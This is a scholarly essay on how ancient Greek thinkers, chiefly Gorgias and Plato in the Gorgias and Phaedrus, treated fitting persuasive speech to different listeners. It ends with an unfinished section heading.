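# Fitting Speech to the Listener: Audience-Adapted Rhetoric from Plato's Phaedrus to Aristotle's Rhetoric

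## Rhetoric in Athens before the Phaedrus

Rhetoric is the skill of persuading people by speech, and the study of that skill. The word comes from the Greek *rhetor*, a man who spoke in public meetings and courts. A persuader has to decide how far to fit a speech to its listeners, and much later argument about that decision goes back to two Greek works of the fourth century BC. In the *Phaedrus*, the Athenian philosopher Plato has his teacher Socrates argue that a master of rhetoric must know the kinds of human soul and give each the speech that will persuade it. In the *Rhetoric*, Plato's pupil Aristotle developed this into a study of what different classes of listener believe, feel and admire. Philosophers have disagreed ever since about what a persuader may do with such knowledge, and they now also disagree about its use by computer programs, which can write a separate message for every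 recipient.

Plato and Aristotle were both responding to the existing trade of rhetoric and to the claims its teachers made for it. All dates are approximate. Plato probably wrote the *Phaedrus* around 370 BC, some years after his first attack on rhetoric in the *Gorgias*. Aristotle began to lecture on the subject in the 350s and was still revising his text in the 330s.

### Courts, assembly and teachers

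Democratic Athens decided public business by debate and vote. As George A. Kennedy explains in the introduction to his translation of Aristotle's *On Rhetoric* (2007), any adult male citizen could speak in the assembly, though in practice a few ambitious men led the debates. The courts worked similarly. The city drew jurors by lot from the male citizens, commonly in panels of 501, though Kennedy puts some at a thousand or more. Athens had no public prosecutors or professional lawyers, so an injured man normally brought his own case and the accused answered in person, each in a set speech.

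The format of Athenian trials helped protect jurors from manipulation without anyone having to plan it. After the prosecutor spoke, jurors heard the defendant, who had every reason to expose a trick. All the jurors also heard the same words at the same time, so a speaker could guess at the crowd's temper but could not promise one thing to the poor jurors and the opposite to the rich ones.

A citizen who might have to defend his property or his life before several hundred strangers had good reason to pay for help, which came in two forms. The cheaper was a handbook. Kennedy traces the first handbook to a Sicilian named Tisias, around 460 BC. Handbooks explained the parts of a courtroom speech (introduction, narration, proof, conclusion) and supplied sample passages to adapt, along with arguments based on what a person would probably have done. Their usual title was *techne logon*, "art of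 words". *Techne* meant more than habitual success, and Plato later insisted that the holder of an art knows why its methods work.

The more expensive way to learn rhetoric was to study with a sophist. Sophists were paid teachers of speaking and civic success, often foreigners, who advertised themselves with display speeches. Gorgias, who came to Athens from Sicily in 427 BC, was among the most famous. His pupils memorised finished speeches, which Aristotle later compared to teaching shoemaking by handing the apprentice a selection of shoes. The criticism is fair, because a pupil taught this way can reproduce an effect without knowing what causes it.

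Many Athenians distrusted rhetoric. In Aristophanes' comedy *Clouds*, staged in 423 BC, an Unjust Speech that admits to being the weaker beats a Just Speech by verbal trickery. "Making the weaker argument the stronger" became a standard reproach. Kennedy partly defends the sophists in *A New History of Classical Rhetoric*, on the grounds that the willingness to argue against common sense also made scientific and social change possible, and that for most of history the claim that the earth circles the sun was the weaker argument.

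### Gorgias on speech as a drug

Gorgias makes the boldest surviving claim for the power of speech in the *Encomium of Helen*, which Rosamond Kent Sprague included in her 1972 collection of the sophists' writings. *Dusza, ciało i potęga słowa w Pochwale Heleny Gorgiasza* (Łapiński 2025), a Polish study of soul and body in the speech, dates it to about 415–410 BC; course notes from Middle Tennessee State University tentatively give 414. Helen had left her Greek husband and gone to Troy with Paris, and the poets blamed her for the war that followed. Gorgias argues that she went because the gods willed it, Paris took her by force, words persuaded her, or she fell in love, and that she deserves no blame in any of these cases.

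The third case, persuasion, is the hardest, because people ordinarily think that a woman who lets someone talk her into something has chosen it. Gorgias begins with poetry, which he defines as speech with metre. It makes its hearers shudder and weep over the fortunes of strangers. Incantations go further and beguile the soul. He argues that speech has this power because people are ignorant. If they remembered the whole past, understood the present and foresaw the future, it would not affect them as it does. Since they cannot, on most subjects most people rely on opinion, which is slippery, so a speaker can replace one opinion with another. As evidence, Gorgias cites astronomers who make incredible things seem true, contests in which a single artful and untruthful speech sways a great crowd, and the quick disputes of philosophers, which show how easily a belief changes.

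He then makes the speech's best-known comparison, that words act on the condition of the soul as drugs act on the body. Just as some drugs end a disease and others end a life, some speeches delight, some frighten, some embolden, and some "drug and bewitch the soul with a kind of evil persuasion". The Greek word for drug, *pharmakon*, means both medicine and poison, and Łapiński chose a neutral Polish term to keep both senses.

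Gorgias concludes that the persuader is the wrongdoer, like a man who uses force, and that it is unjust to accuse the woman he persuaded. This excuses far too much. On his reasoning, no juror could be blamed for condemning an innocent man after a clever speech, and no citizen for voting for a disastrous war. Gorgias gives no test for telling a listener overpowered by words from one who didn't bother to think. He half admits the problem when he writes that persuasion has the form of necessity but not the same power. It is hard to know how much of the speech he meant, since he ends by calling it a diversion for himself. Kennedy nonetheless finds serious ideas in it about speech and human psychology, and that seems right. We can accept that Helen was less free than her accusers supposed, or that Paris deserves some of the blame, without believing she was helpless.

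Gorgias's drug comparison, however, leaves out differences between listeners, an omission that matters for the later development of rhetoric. He observes that different drugs draw different fluids out of the body and that different speeches produce different emotions. But he never considers that the same dose might cure one patient and kill another, so he never asks what a speaker would need to know about the particular soul in front of him.

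### The charge in Plato's Gorgias

Plato's first long answer is the *Gorgias* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), a dialogue named after the sophist. In it, Socrates questions Gorgias, then his young follower Polus, and then their Athenian host Callicles. Kennedy dates the dialogue to about 385 BC in one book and about 380 in another, but it is set a generation earlier. It contains the first datable use of the noun *rhetorike*. Edward Schiappa has argued that Plato coined the word, although Gorgias and Polus accept it in the dialogue without surprise. The Gorgias of the dialogue is Plato's character, and Barney (2010), in *Gorgias' Defense*, warns that the historical man's views are difficult to pin down.

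In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates arrives too late for one of Gorgias's display speeches and asks for a conversation in short questions and answers. The Greek verb for this kind of discussion was *dialegesthai*, the source of the term "dialectic". In the *Phaedrus*, Plato uses dialectic to mean reasoning that defines things and divides them by their real kinds; Aristotle later used it to mean arguing by question and answer from accepted opinions. When Polus is asked what Gorgias's art is, he replies that it is the finest of all. Socrates remarks that Polus has had more practice in rhetoric than in discussion, because he praised the art without saying what it was.

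Gorgias defines rhetoric as the ability to persuade judges in the courts, statesmen in the council and the people in the assembly. Socrates points out that a teacher of arithmetic also persuades his pupils, so the definition must say which kind of persuasion rhetoric produces. He gets Gorgias to agree that learning differs from believing, because a belief can be false and knowledge cannot, but that people who have learned and people who merely believe have both been persuaded. One kind of persuasion therefore gives knowledge and another gives belief without knowledge, and Gorgias concedes that the orator produces the second. Socrates explains that nobody could teach so large a crowd such important matters in so short a time.

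Gorgias is not embarrassed by this. He boasts that he has often visited the sick with his brother, a doctor, and persuaded patients to accept treatment when the doctor could not. He says that if an orator and a doctor competed before any assembly for the post of city physician, the orator would win. He then adds that a teacher of rhetoric, like a boxing teacher, passes on his skill for just use, and that people should blame the pupil who abuses it, not the teacher. Barney objects that boxing pupils seldom beat their parents, so nobody expects their teachers to prevent it, whereas abuse of rhetoric is so predictable that Gorgias defends himself before anyone accuses him. She also notes that in a later dialogue, the *Philebus*, a character recalls Gorgias boasting that persuasion enslaves people with their own consent and without force. That boast is hard to reconcile with the defence of Helen,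 which needs persuasion to resemble force.

Polus then takes over and asks what art Socrates thinks rhetoric is. Socrates answers that it is an *empeiria* rather than an art. The word literally means "experience", though Lamb translates it as "habitude" and others as "knack". Polus had used the same word earlier, when he declared that experience guides human life by art.

Plato's argument for this starts from the difference between being in good condition and only seeming to be, which applies to both body and soul. Four real arts care for them, gymnastic and medicine for the body and legislation and justice for the soul. Each art has a counterfeit, a form of flattery that relies on guesswork rather than knowledge but passes for the real thing.

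| | Art, which aims at the good | Its counterfeit, which aims at pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Body | gymnastic | self-adornment |
| Body | medicine | cookery |
| Soul | legislation | sophistry |
| Soul | justice | rhetoric |

Socrates therefore says that rhetoric is to justice as cookery is to medicine. He argues that if a cook and a doctor had to compete before boys, or men as foolish as boys, over who understood wholesome food, the doctor would starve. The audience is part of the problem, since cookery can pass for medicine only because the judges go by taste, and rhetoric can pass for justice only where jurors judge in a similar way.

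Socrates makes two complaints in this passage without separating them. The first is that rhetoric cannot explain the nature of what it applies and so cannot state the cause of its effects, and he refuses to call anything so irrational an art. The second is that it aims at the pleasant and ignores the best, which makes it flattery. Either fault can occur without the other. A confectioner might know exactly why sugar and fat taste good and not care about anyone's health, and a devoted friend might want only your good and have no idea how to bring it about. Plato may have thought that knowledge and concern for the good must go together, because whoever really understands a body understands what health is. He does not argue for this in the passage, and it matters because a persuader who understood his methods but still aimed only to please would be more dangerous than any sophist.

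The charge of flattery is also weaker than it looks. Gorgias's own example counts against it, since he persuaded a patient to undergo surgery or cautery, which is painful but presumably did the patient good. Socrates admits he does not know whether he is describing the rhetoric that Gorgias practises. He also cannot object to long speeches as such, since he has just made one, and he apologises for it by telling Polus that his short answers had not been understood. Irani (2024), in *The Purpose of Rhetorical Form in Plato*, concludes from this and similar passages that Plato cares less about the form of a speech than about whether it helps the hearer to understand.

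Isocrates, the great teacher of rhetoric in Plato's day, and Aristotle after him both make a common reply to Plato, that good things in general can do harm in the wrong hands. Barney argues that this reply misses Plato's complaint, which was about what rhetoric is and not about its consequences. On Plato's account, an orator who never harmed anyone would still be working by knack.

Late in the dialogue, Socrates repeats the comparison for Callicles and adds a detail that anticipates the *Phaedrus*. Doctors, he says, have studied the nature of the person they treat and the reasons for what they do, while cooks have studied neither the nature nor the cause of pleasure and rely on memory of what usually happens. He also says that one can please a whole crowd of souls at once in this way, as flute-players do, without considering what is best for them. An orator who does this does not need to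 distinguish one listener from another.

Some ancient readers took the *Gorgias* as Plato's verdict on rhetoric as such. In the *Institutio Oratoria*, written in the first century AD, the Roman teacher Quintilian complained that most of them knew only a few badly chosen extracts from the dialogue and had not read the rest of Plato. His complaint was fair, because Plato uses the comparison with medicine both to condemn the orators of his day and to describe what a better one would have to do. A doctor knows what a body is, how bodies differ, and why a given treatment works on a particular body. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato returns to the physician as a model for the speaker. This raises a question the *Gorgias* had not answered, which is what a person would have to know about souls, and about the effects of speeches on them, before persuasion could count as an art.

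## Plato's procedure for matching speeches to kinds of soul

Late in the *Phaedrus*, after three speeches about love, Plato describes what a speaker needs to know. Socrates meets Phaedrus, an enthusiast for oratory, outside the walls of Athens. Phaedrus has spent the morning with Lysias, whom he thinks the cleverest writer of the day, and is carrying a copy of one of Lysias's speeches. They sit down by the river Ilisus, where Phaedrus reads the speech aloud and Socrates answers it with two of his own. They then discuss what makes any speech good or bad.

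### The man with the drugs

Socrates runs through the contents of the rhetoric handbooks, from the preamble to the closing recapitulation, along with the specialities of particular teachers. Thrasymachus of Chalcedon, for example, boasted that he could inflame a crowd and then soothe it again like a man casting a spell. Phaedrus thinks these techniques have great power. Socrates asks him to imagine someone who tells Eryximachus or his father Acumenus, both doctors, that he can heat or cool people's bodies, make them vomit and move their bowels, and that he is therefore a physician and can make physicians of others. Phaedrus says the doctors would ask whether he knew whom to treat in these ways, when, and how much. The man does not know, and expects his pupils to work that out for themselves. Phaedrus concludes that he must be mad, someone who has read a book or stumbled on a few medicines.

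Socrates' would-be doctor may be able to produce every effect he claims for his drugs, but he can't say which patient needs them. Gorgias had compared speeches with drugs, and Plato continues the comparison from where Gorgias left it. Socrates adds a would-be tragedian who can write pitiful or menacing passages to order, and a would-be musician who can sound the highest and lowest notes on his strings. Such people know only the preliminaries of an art. The same is true of the handbook writers, who teach the devices but leave pupils to discover how to use them persuasively and combine them into a whole speech, as if that were a minor matter.

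Socrates' complaint in the physician passage differs from the charge of flattery in the *Gorgias*, because he doesn't accuse the man with the drugs of trying to please his patients. According to *Eros in Plato's Phaedrus* (2010), Plato rejects the sophists' rhetoric because it fails at its own job, composing persuasive speeches. The physician passage supports that reading, but the reading is incomplete, since Socrates soon says that rhetoric should give a soul virtues as well as convictions, just as medicine gives a body health and strength. Still, he presents the knowledge of souls as something a speaker needs in order to persuade at all.

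### Five tasks for the speaker

Socrates takes his method from medicine and credits it to Hippocrates, the famous doctor, although no surviving work under Hippocrates's name contains it. To understand the nature of anything, you first ask whether it is simple or has several forms. You then ask of each form what it can act on and what can act on it. When he applies this to the soul and adds what a speaker must do in practice, his instructions come to five tasks:

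1. Establish whether the soul is uniform or, like the body, has several forms.
2. Explain what each form does, and to what, and what affects it.
3. Classify the kinds of speech and the kinds of soul, match them, and explain why a given kind of speech convinces one kind of soul and fails with another.
4. Recognise, on meeting an actual person, which kind he is.
5. Know when to speak and when to hold back, and when brevity, an appeal to pity or exaggeration suits the moment.

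The matching produces rules of the form "speeches of a certain kind easily persuade people of a certain character, on a certain issue, for a certain reason." The reason distinguishes such a rule from the knack that Socrates dismissed in the *Gorgias*. Suppose a speaker has noticed that old soldiers respond well to short speeches. If this is because they distrust polish, a long speech in plain words should work too, but if it is because they tire easily, it won't. A speaker who knows only that short speeches work can't tell which explanation is true, so when a case takes an hour to explain, he won't know whether a long, plain speech would persuade them.

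Socrates wavers over how strong these rules are. He first says that the right kind of speech necessarily convinces its kind of soul and necessarily fails to convince another kind. A few lines later, he makes the weaker and more plausible claim that some people are easy to persuade with a given kind of speech and others are difficult.

A student can learn the classification in a classroom, but recognizing the kinds of soul in actual people takes practice. In Harold North Fowler's translation, Socrates says that the student must be able to follow the kinds with his senses in practical life, or he will get nothing from the lectures he has heard. Socrates returns to the handbook devices only after this, when the speaker can answer the doctors' questions about whom, when and how much.

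Isocrates had already made part of this criticism. In *Against the Sophists*, written about 390 BC, he said that the forms of speech are fairly easy to learn, but that it is hard to choose, mix and arrange them without missing the *kairos*, the right moment. Elizabeth Asmis, in *Psychagogia in Plato's Phaedrus*, shows that Plato uses the same word differently. Isocrates requires a speech to suit its subject and occasion, while Plato's *kairos* is the time to use a particular kind of speech with a particular person. Asmis says Isocrates never considered a knowledge of the types of soul.

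Plato is less clear about how much the speaker must know before he starts. Socrates asks whether anyone can understand the soul without understanding "the whole". Alexander Nehamas and Paul Woodruff translate this as the nature of the world as a whole, while Fowler translates it as the nature of the whole man. Fowler's version requires the speaker to know psychology and perhaps some physiology, while Nehamas and Woodruff's requires cosmology. The context favours Nehamas and Woodruff, because Socrates has just said that Pericles, the leading Athenian statesman of the previous century, became the greatest of orators by studying nature with the philosopher Anaxagoras. But it is hard to see how cosmology would help a speaker win over a jury, and Socrates gives no example.

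### Leading the soul

Socrates can put the soul at the centre of rhetoric because he has already defined rhetoric as a *psychagogia*, a leading of the soul by means of speech. He says that people practise it in private as well as in courts and public meetings, which surprises Phaedrus, who has heard of it only in lawsuits and assemblies. The orator of the *Gorgias* dealt with crowds, but an art that also covers a conversation between two people has to include some way of understanding the other person.

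Asmis finds that the earliest attested words related to *psychagogia* referred to conjuring up the souls of the dead, and that the sense of alluring or beguiling the living developed from this. Aristophanes played on both meanings in his comedy *Birds*, staged in 414 BC, in which Socrates conjures souls beside a lake. The cowardly Peisander comes there to get back the spirit that deserted him while he was still alive, and Socrates' friend Chaerephon comes up from the underworld for the blood of a sacrificed camel. Isocrates used the related verb for the way poets charm an audience with rhythm, and Plato used it in the *Timaeus* for images that beguile the desiring part of the soul. Plato's first readers would therefore have heard in the definition something close to Gorgias's drugging and bewitching.

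Asmis argues that he meant them to. When Socrates returns to the word at 271c, he relies on its literal parts, "soul" and "leading", to conclude that a speaker must know the kinds of soul, and by then it means guidance. She builds on this to answer the old complaint that the *Phaedrus* falls into two unrelated halves, speeches about love followed by a discussion of rhetoric and writing. The complaint has some force because Socrates says that a speech should hang together like a living creature, with a head, a middle and feet. On Asmis's reading, the whole dialogue moves from one sort of soul-leading to the other. At the start a clever speech has beguiled Phaedrus, and by the end Socrates has guided him to a better idea of what speeches are for. Brown (2021), in *Soul-Leading in Plato's Phaedrus and the Iconic Character of Being*, also uses this term to unify the dialogue, but calls it rare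 and ambiguous.

Asmis's reading is open to doubt because the noun occurs only twice, both times in the second half, and a theme as broad as influencing people through speech would fit many dialogues. She also believes that Isocrates was Plato's hidden target throughout, and that Socrates's first speech imitates him. Some of the allusions she relies on are, as she admits, hard to prove and persuasive only in combination. But her account of how Socrates handles Phaedrus doesn't depend on Isocrates, and it explains why a dialogue about fitting speech to souls begins with three speeches to the same listener.

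### The list that Socrates never gives

Socrates says that there are "so-and-so many" kinds of soul, each "of such-and-such a sort", but he never specifies their number or character. He says that the actual words would be very difficult to give, and offers instead to explain how one should write them. Readers have to look for the missing details elsewhere in the dialogue, where four places might supply them.

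Only one of the dialogue's classifications of souls comes with a full count. In his second speech, Socrates sorts souls that have fallen from heaven into nine grades of human life, according to how much of the truth they saw there. The best souls become philosophers or lovers of beauty, followed by lawful kings and commanders, then by statesmen, household managers and financiers, and then by athletic trainers and doctors. Below them come prophets and priests, poets, manual workers and farmers, sophists and demagogues, and finally tyrants. The grades measure how good a life is, and Socrates doesn't suggest that a farmer responds to one kind of speech and a priest to another. An orator could easily sort listeners by grade, since he can usually find out what a man does for a living, but he would have no reason to expect the same speech to persuade everyone in a grade. Financiers and statesmen,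 for example, are grouped together because their souls saw about as much of the truth.

The followers of the gods are a better candidate for Plato's kinds of soul. In the same speech, Socrates says that before birth each soul travelled in the procession of a particular god, and that it still takes after that god. Followers of Zeus look for a beloved with a talent for philosophy and for guiding others, and followers of Hera look for a kingly character. Followers of Ares turn murderous if they suspect that their beloved has wronged them. A speaker could use this account, since it at least describes what different people want and how they react to provocation. It even includes persuasion fitted to a type, because each lover persuades and trains his beloved to live after their god's pattern. But the lover picks someone whose nature resembles his own. An orator has to persuade people unlike himself,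 and Socrates doesn't say how a follower of Zeus should talk to a follower of Ares.

Socrates compares the soul to a charioteer driving two winged horses. One horse loves honour and obeys spoken commands. The other is shaggy, "deaf as a post", and barely gives way to whip and goad. With this image he answers the procedure's opening question, whether the soul is simple or complex. A speaker could also learn from it that words alone control one part of us and hardly affect another. Every human soul has the same three parts, so the image doesn't divide people into kinds, though one could divide them by which part is in charge. Socrates comes near this when he contrasts lovers who live by philosophy with lovers who live by ambition and sometimes give in to the bad horse, but he never turns the contrast into advice for speakers.

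At 277c, Socrates sums up by saying that a speaker should offer complex speeches to a complex soul and simple ones to a simple soul. This is the only place where he pairs a kind of speech with a kind of soul, and the pairing has little content. If every human soul has a charioteer and two horses, none is simple in the earlier sense, so "simple" must now mean something else, perhaps a person whose desires don't conflict, or one with little education. The distinction matters to Socrates, who says early in the dialogue that he is still trying to learn whether he is a beast more complicated than the monster Typhon or a gentler, simpler creature. But he gives no reason why a complex soul should need a complex speech, so by the standard he set a few pages earlier, the rule is a knack rather than an art.

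Plato most likely left the list out because he didn't have it. Just before this summary, Socrates criticises writing because a written text reaches people who have no business with it and can't tell whom to address and whom to leave alone. That explains why a handbook can't recognise a listener's kind of soul for the speaker, but not why the classification is missing. The classification consists of general truths about kinds and causes, which a book could contain as easily as a list of diseases. Socrates himself says we should not believe that Thrasymachus and his colleagues write with art until they include it in their handbooks.

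### How Socrates handles Phaedrus

Plato demonstrates at length how a speaker can know his listener. Phaedrus protests that an amateur like him could never recite Lysias's speech from memory. Socrates replies that if he doesn't know his Phaedrus, he must have forgotten who he is himself, and then describes Phaedrus's morning. He says Phaedrus made Lysias repeat the speech many times, borrowed the text, pored over his favourite parts, and went for a walk to practise it. When Phaedrus met a man sick with a passion for speeches, he was delighted but played coy, although he would eventually have recited it even to an unwilling audience. Socrates then asks to see what Phaedrus is holding in his left hand under his cloak, which turns out to be the manuscript. Socrates knows most of this from long acquaintance with Phaedrus, but he discovers the manuscript by looking.

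Asmis divides what follows into four stages. In the first, Socrates joins in by asking to hear the speech, in which a man tries to seduce a beautiful boy by arguing that a boy does better to grant his favours to someone who isn't in love with him. After reading it, Phaedrus asks for his opinion. Socrates says he is overcome, but by Phaedrus's delight in reading. Asmis notes that Socrates has moved his enthusiasm from the speech to the listener. Socrates has also learned something useful about Phaedrus, who praises the speech for its choice of words and its completeness without saying whether it is true.

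Socrates then competes with Lysias on those terms. He complains that Lysias made the same point two or three times, and after much coaxing he delivers a better-organised speech for the same side. It opens by defining love as an irrational desire for bodily beauty, and the arguments against lovers follow from that definition. Phaedrus, who loves speeches but has never asked what they assume, thus gets his first lesson in definition in a form he can enjoy. Socrates stops halfway, after attacking the lover but before praising the non-lover, and prepares to leave. Phaedrus is bewildered and wants to hear more.

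The third stage is Socrates' second speech, which he calls a palinode, or recantation. It praises love as a madness sent by the gods, using the images of the charioteer, the procession of souls and the growing of wings. Socrates says afterwards that Phaedrus forced the poetical language on him. He addresses the speech to a "beautiful boy", and when he asks where the boy is, Phaedrus answers that he is right there. Scholars who put Phaedrus at about forty take this as a joke, while Asmis thinks he is young and answers sincerely. In either case the speech is for Phaedrus, and it succeeds, since he joins Socrates in praying that Lysias will turn to philosophy and worries that any reply by Lysias would seem weak.

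Phaedrus still praises the speech as a connoisseur, though, telling Socrates that it was much better done than his first one. Asmis concludes that Phaedrus has little idea of what the new kind of love involves. Moore (2014) goes further in *Arguing for the Immortality of the Soul in the Palinode*. The palinode contains a short proof that the soul is immortal because it moves itself, and Moore argues that Socrates made the proof fallacious on purpose, to show Phaedrus that tidy reasoning, like beautiful images, can persuade without deserving belief. This intention is hard to establish, because a deliberately bad argument looks the same on the page as an honest mistake. But Phaedrus raises no objection to the proof when the speech ends, as we would expect of someone who listens for style.

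In the last stage, Socrates switches from speeches to question and answer. He calls on some arguments to come forward and convince Phaedrus that he will never speak properly on any subject unless he pursues philosophy properly. A different listener might take up philosophy for the sake of justice or the care of his soul, but Phaedrus wants to speak well, so Socrates offers him philosophy as the way to do it. The examples also suit Phaedrus. He says at the start of the dialogue that he is out walking on the advice of the doctor Acumenus, and Socrates later imagines Acumenus questioning the man with the drugs.

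The order of the stages matters because the listener changes along the way. Questions about definition would probably have bored Phaedrus at the start, when he had a new speech to show off, but he is ready for them after the palinode. If Socrates had judged only that Phaedrus loves speeches, and that such people like elaborate ones, he would have known how to begin but not how to go on.

Phaedrus also understands Socrates' character. When Socrates hesitates before his first speech, Phaedrus says that if he doesn't know Socrates, he has forgotten himself, and accuses Socrates of playing coy. He then swears by the plane tree that he will never read or report another speech to Socrates unless Socrates speaks. In Fowler's 1914 translation of Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates calls him a "wretch" and protests at how well he has found out how to make a lover of discourse do his will. Each man knows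 the other's weakness and uses it openly.

Socrates' handling of Phaedrus is weaker evidence for the procedure than it seems. Socrates recognises what Phaedrus is like, chooses his moments, changes his style, and persuades him. But he never says what kind of soul Phaedrus has, which other people share it, or why speeches like these should work on it. A tactful friend with no theory could do everything Socrates does, and Socrates himself says he has no art of speaking, though he may be teasing, as he often is when he claims ignorance. Even if he is, Plato wrote both sides of the conversation, and persuading a listener whom the author invented or reshaped can't show whether the method works.

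### Where the procedure could fail

Phaedrus suspects that the procedure can't be carried out. He calls it a major undertaking, and later says that what Socrates describes is wonderful, if only it could be done. Socrates answers that effort towards a noble goal is itself noble, which doesn't show that the task is feasible. The size of the task depends on how finely the speaker divides souls and speeches. With nine kinds of soul, as in the list of lives, and ten kinds of speech, he has ninety pairings to explain. The rules also depend on the issue, so twenty issues would raise the total to 1,800. Using fewer kinds shortens the work but groups together people who respond differently. Using more brings each kind closer to a single person, and Aristotle later said that no art gives an account of individuals. Socrates says that the speaker should keep dividing until he reaches a kind that can't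 be divided further, but he doesn't explain how to recognize one.

A more ordinary danger is that the speaker misjudges the listener's soul. People conceal what they are like. In the *Phaedrus*, Phaedrus hides the manuscript, Socrates pretends to be reluctant, and the speaker in Socrates's first speech is a lover who pretends not to be one. Socrates sees through Phaedrus because he has known him for a long time, whereas the handbook reader has to identify a stranger on sight. If he gets it wrong, he may do worse than a speaker with no classification, because he will confidently use a speech that suits somebody else. In conversation he can notice the mistake from the first answer and try something different, but in a set speech to a court he may not learn of it until the verdict.

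The hardest case is a mixed audience, which was the normal one in Athens. Socrates says that his art works in public as well as in private, and that the speaker must be able to list the characters present in any audience, but he doesn't say what to do with the list. If a speech that convinces one kind of person fails to convince another, then a speech to 501 jurors will lose some of them however well the speaker has studied them. The speaker could include something for everyone, but the parts meant for one group would bore or annoy the others. Or he could speak only to the most numerous kinds, since 251 votes would win the case. Because the city chose jurors by lot, he would have to judge which kinds were most numerous mostly by looking at them.

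## Whether Plato's art can be used to deceive

Socrates wants a speaker to recognise each listener's kind of soul and choose the speech that will persuade it. A speaker with this ability might use it to defraud people. Socrates also wants the speaker to know the truth about his subject, to work for an end that pleases the gods, and to prefer speech that can answer questions. He defends some of these apparent moral safeguards as ways to persuade more effectively, which a swindler also wants to do. Scholars disagree about whether anything in the *Phaedrus* would keep a swindler from mastering the art.

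### Knowing the truth in order to mislead

Phaedrus has heard that an orator needs to know only what his judges will think just or good, not what is. Socrates asks him to imagine that neither of them knows what a horse is, but that Socrates knows Phaedrus believes it to be the tame animal with the longest ears. Socrates then composes an earnest speech urging Phaedrus to buy one for the wars, in which he praises the donkey and calls it a horse. Phaedrus finds this ridiculous. Socrates says that an orator who has studied the crowd's opinions but knows nothing of good and evil does the same thing, with worse results, when he persuades a city to do wrong.

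The story gives a moral reason for knowing the truth, since ignorant speakers do harm without meaning to. It doesn't apply to a speaker who knows he is passing off a donkey as a horse. It also partly supports Phaedrus's position, because the speech might well have persuaded him. Moore (2013), in *Deception and Knowledge in the Phaedrus*, distinguishes "audience knowledge", of what listeners believe, from "objective knowledge", of how things are. He argues that audience knowledge is enough if speaking well means only persuading, but that a speaker needs both if it also means benefiting the people he persuades.

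Socrates could have said at this point that good speaking must benefit the listener. Instead he argues that even a deceiver needs objective knowledge, and puts the argument to Phaedrus as six questions, which amount to this:

1. Deception happens more easily between things that differ a little than between things that differ a lot.
2. A speaker who moves by small steps is more likely to reach the opposite position unnoticed than one who moves by large steps.
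3. So anyone who means to deceive others, and to escape deception himself, must know exactly how things resemble and differ from one another.
4. A person who doesn't know the truth about a thing can't judge how closely other things resemble it.
5. People who hold false beliefs came to them through certain resemblances.
6. So only someone who knows what each thing is can lead others by resemblances from the truth to its opposite, or avoid such treatment himself.

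To take an invented example, a speaker who wants a jury to excuse a theft might lead them gradually to see it as generous. He could begin with a man who takes bread from a full storehouse for a starving neighbour, go on to one who gives away grain that would have rotted, and only then come to his client, who spent a miser's money on his friends. Each case is close enough to the last for the jurors to go along. On Socrates' account, only someone who understands theft could choose the cases well, so knowing the truth helps the speaker deceive.

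Moore thinks the argument fails to prove even this. Phaedrus accepts its first two steps because he takes the "small steps" to be resemblances that the listener would accept. In the third, Socrates slips in a two-word Greek phrase meaning "of the things that are", and from then on he is talking about reality, though nothing he has said connects reality to what the listener would accept. Moore concludes that a deceiver needs to know what his listeners believe, and perhaps some technique. Plato does argue in another dialogue, the *Hippias Minor*, that knowledge makes a better liar, since an ignorant liar may tell the truth by accident. Moore sets this aside, arguing that a liar only has to say something false, while a deceiver has to get someone to believe it.

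*Rhetoric and Philosophy in Plato's Phaedrus* (Werner, 2010) quotes a passage by John Cooper that offers a reply to Moore. Cooper says that when most people treat some feature of an act as a sign that the act was wrong, it is because acts with that feature really do resemble wrong acts. Whoever understands wrongness will therefore be best at predicting which features will impress a jury. This supplies the missing connection between belief and reality, but only where people's beliefs roughly follow the truth. It doesn't apply to selling the donkey, where a man who had studied horses all his life would have no advantage over one who had merely heard that Phaedrus thinks horses have long ears.

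Knowing the truth does help a deceiver in a more ordinary way, because he can then tell which of his claims an opponent could refute, but it isn't necessary. The listener is no safer whether Socrates or Moore is right about the argument. On Socrates' view the swindler has to study hard, which makes him more dangerous, and on Moore's he can deceive without studying.

Moore also believes that Socrates made the fallacy on purpose. Socrates leads Phaedrus by small, plausible steps to the opposite of the view Phaedrus started with, which is the technique Socrates is describing, and to do this he needs only to know Phaedrus. Moore's reading fits the passage well, but it is no easier to establish than his similar claim about the proof of immortality, and the criticism of the argument does not depend on it.

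### What Socrates tells Tisias

Socrates returns to the deceiver's point of view when he takes up the handbook writer Tisias. According to Tisias, nobody in a law court cares about truth, and a speaker should aim for the probable, meaning what most people think. His example is a weak but brave man who beats up a strong coward and takes his cloak. Tisias says that neither should tell the truth at the trial. The coward should say that several men attacked him, since he won't want to admit what happened. The thief should insist that they were alone, and then ask how a weak man like him could have attacked such a strong one.

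Addressing Tisias as though he were present, Socrates says that the probable persuades people because it resembles the truth, so the person who knows the truth will be best at finding what is probable. He says that learning the truth about things and about one's hearers takes much work, which a sensible man would do in order to say and do what pleases the gods, not to speak and act before other people. But he adds that this work is also the best way to achieve Tisias' own ends, if anyone wants them.

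Taken literally, this makes pleasing the gods a reason to learn the art but not part of what a student learns. The same training would serve a man who wants to please the gods and one who wants to get away with stealing a cloak. Yunis (2005), in *Eros in Plato's Phaedrus and the Shape of Greek Rhetoric*, accepts that Socrates hints here that the true speaker will adopt a philosopher's aims, but points out that Plato gives no argument at this point to make rhetoric depend on philosophy. The speaker must know the truth but may hide it when it suits him. Yunis says that nothing in the second half of the dialogue stops the speaker from using his skill for "purely personal, corrupt, or destructive ends".

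The best evidence against Yunis that benefiting the listener is part of the art itself is the comparison with medicine, where Socrates says that the speaker gives the soul virtue. But in the same sentence he also speaks of giving the soul whatever conviction one wishes, an aim Tisias would welcome.

Socrates' remark about hard work might discourage a few scoundrels, since somebody who only wants to win lawsuits will look for an easier method, such as the one in Tisias' handbook. But the deterrent lasts only as long as knowledge of souls is hard to acquire, and a patient or very ambitious scoundrel could do the work.

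In other dialogues Plato limits rhetoric from outside the art itself. Yunis notes that in the *Statesman* rhetoric is one of a wise ruler's tools, along with myths, noble lies and force. In the *Laws* Plato forbids the citizens to practise artful deception, while the lawgiver writes persuasive introductions to the laws. The citizens still have to trust whoever is persuading them, but these dialogues, unlike the *Phaedrus*, make someone responsible for deciding what rhetoric is for.

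### Words that cannot answer questions

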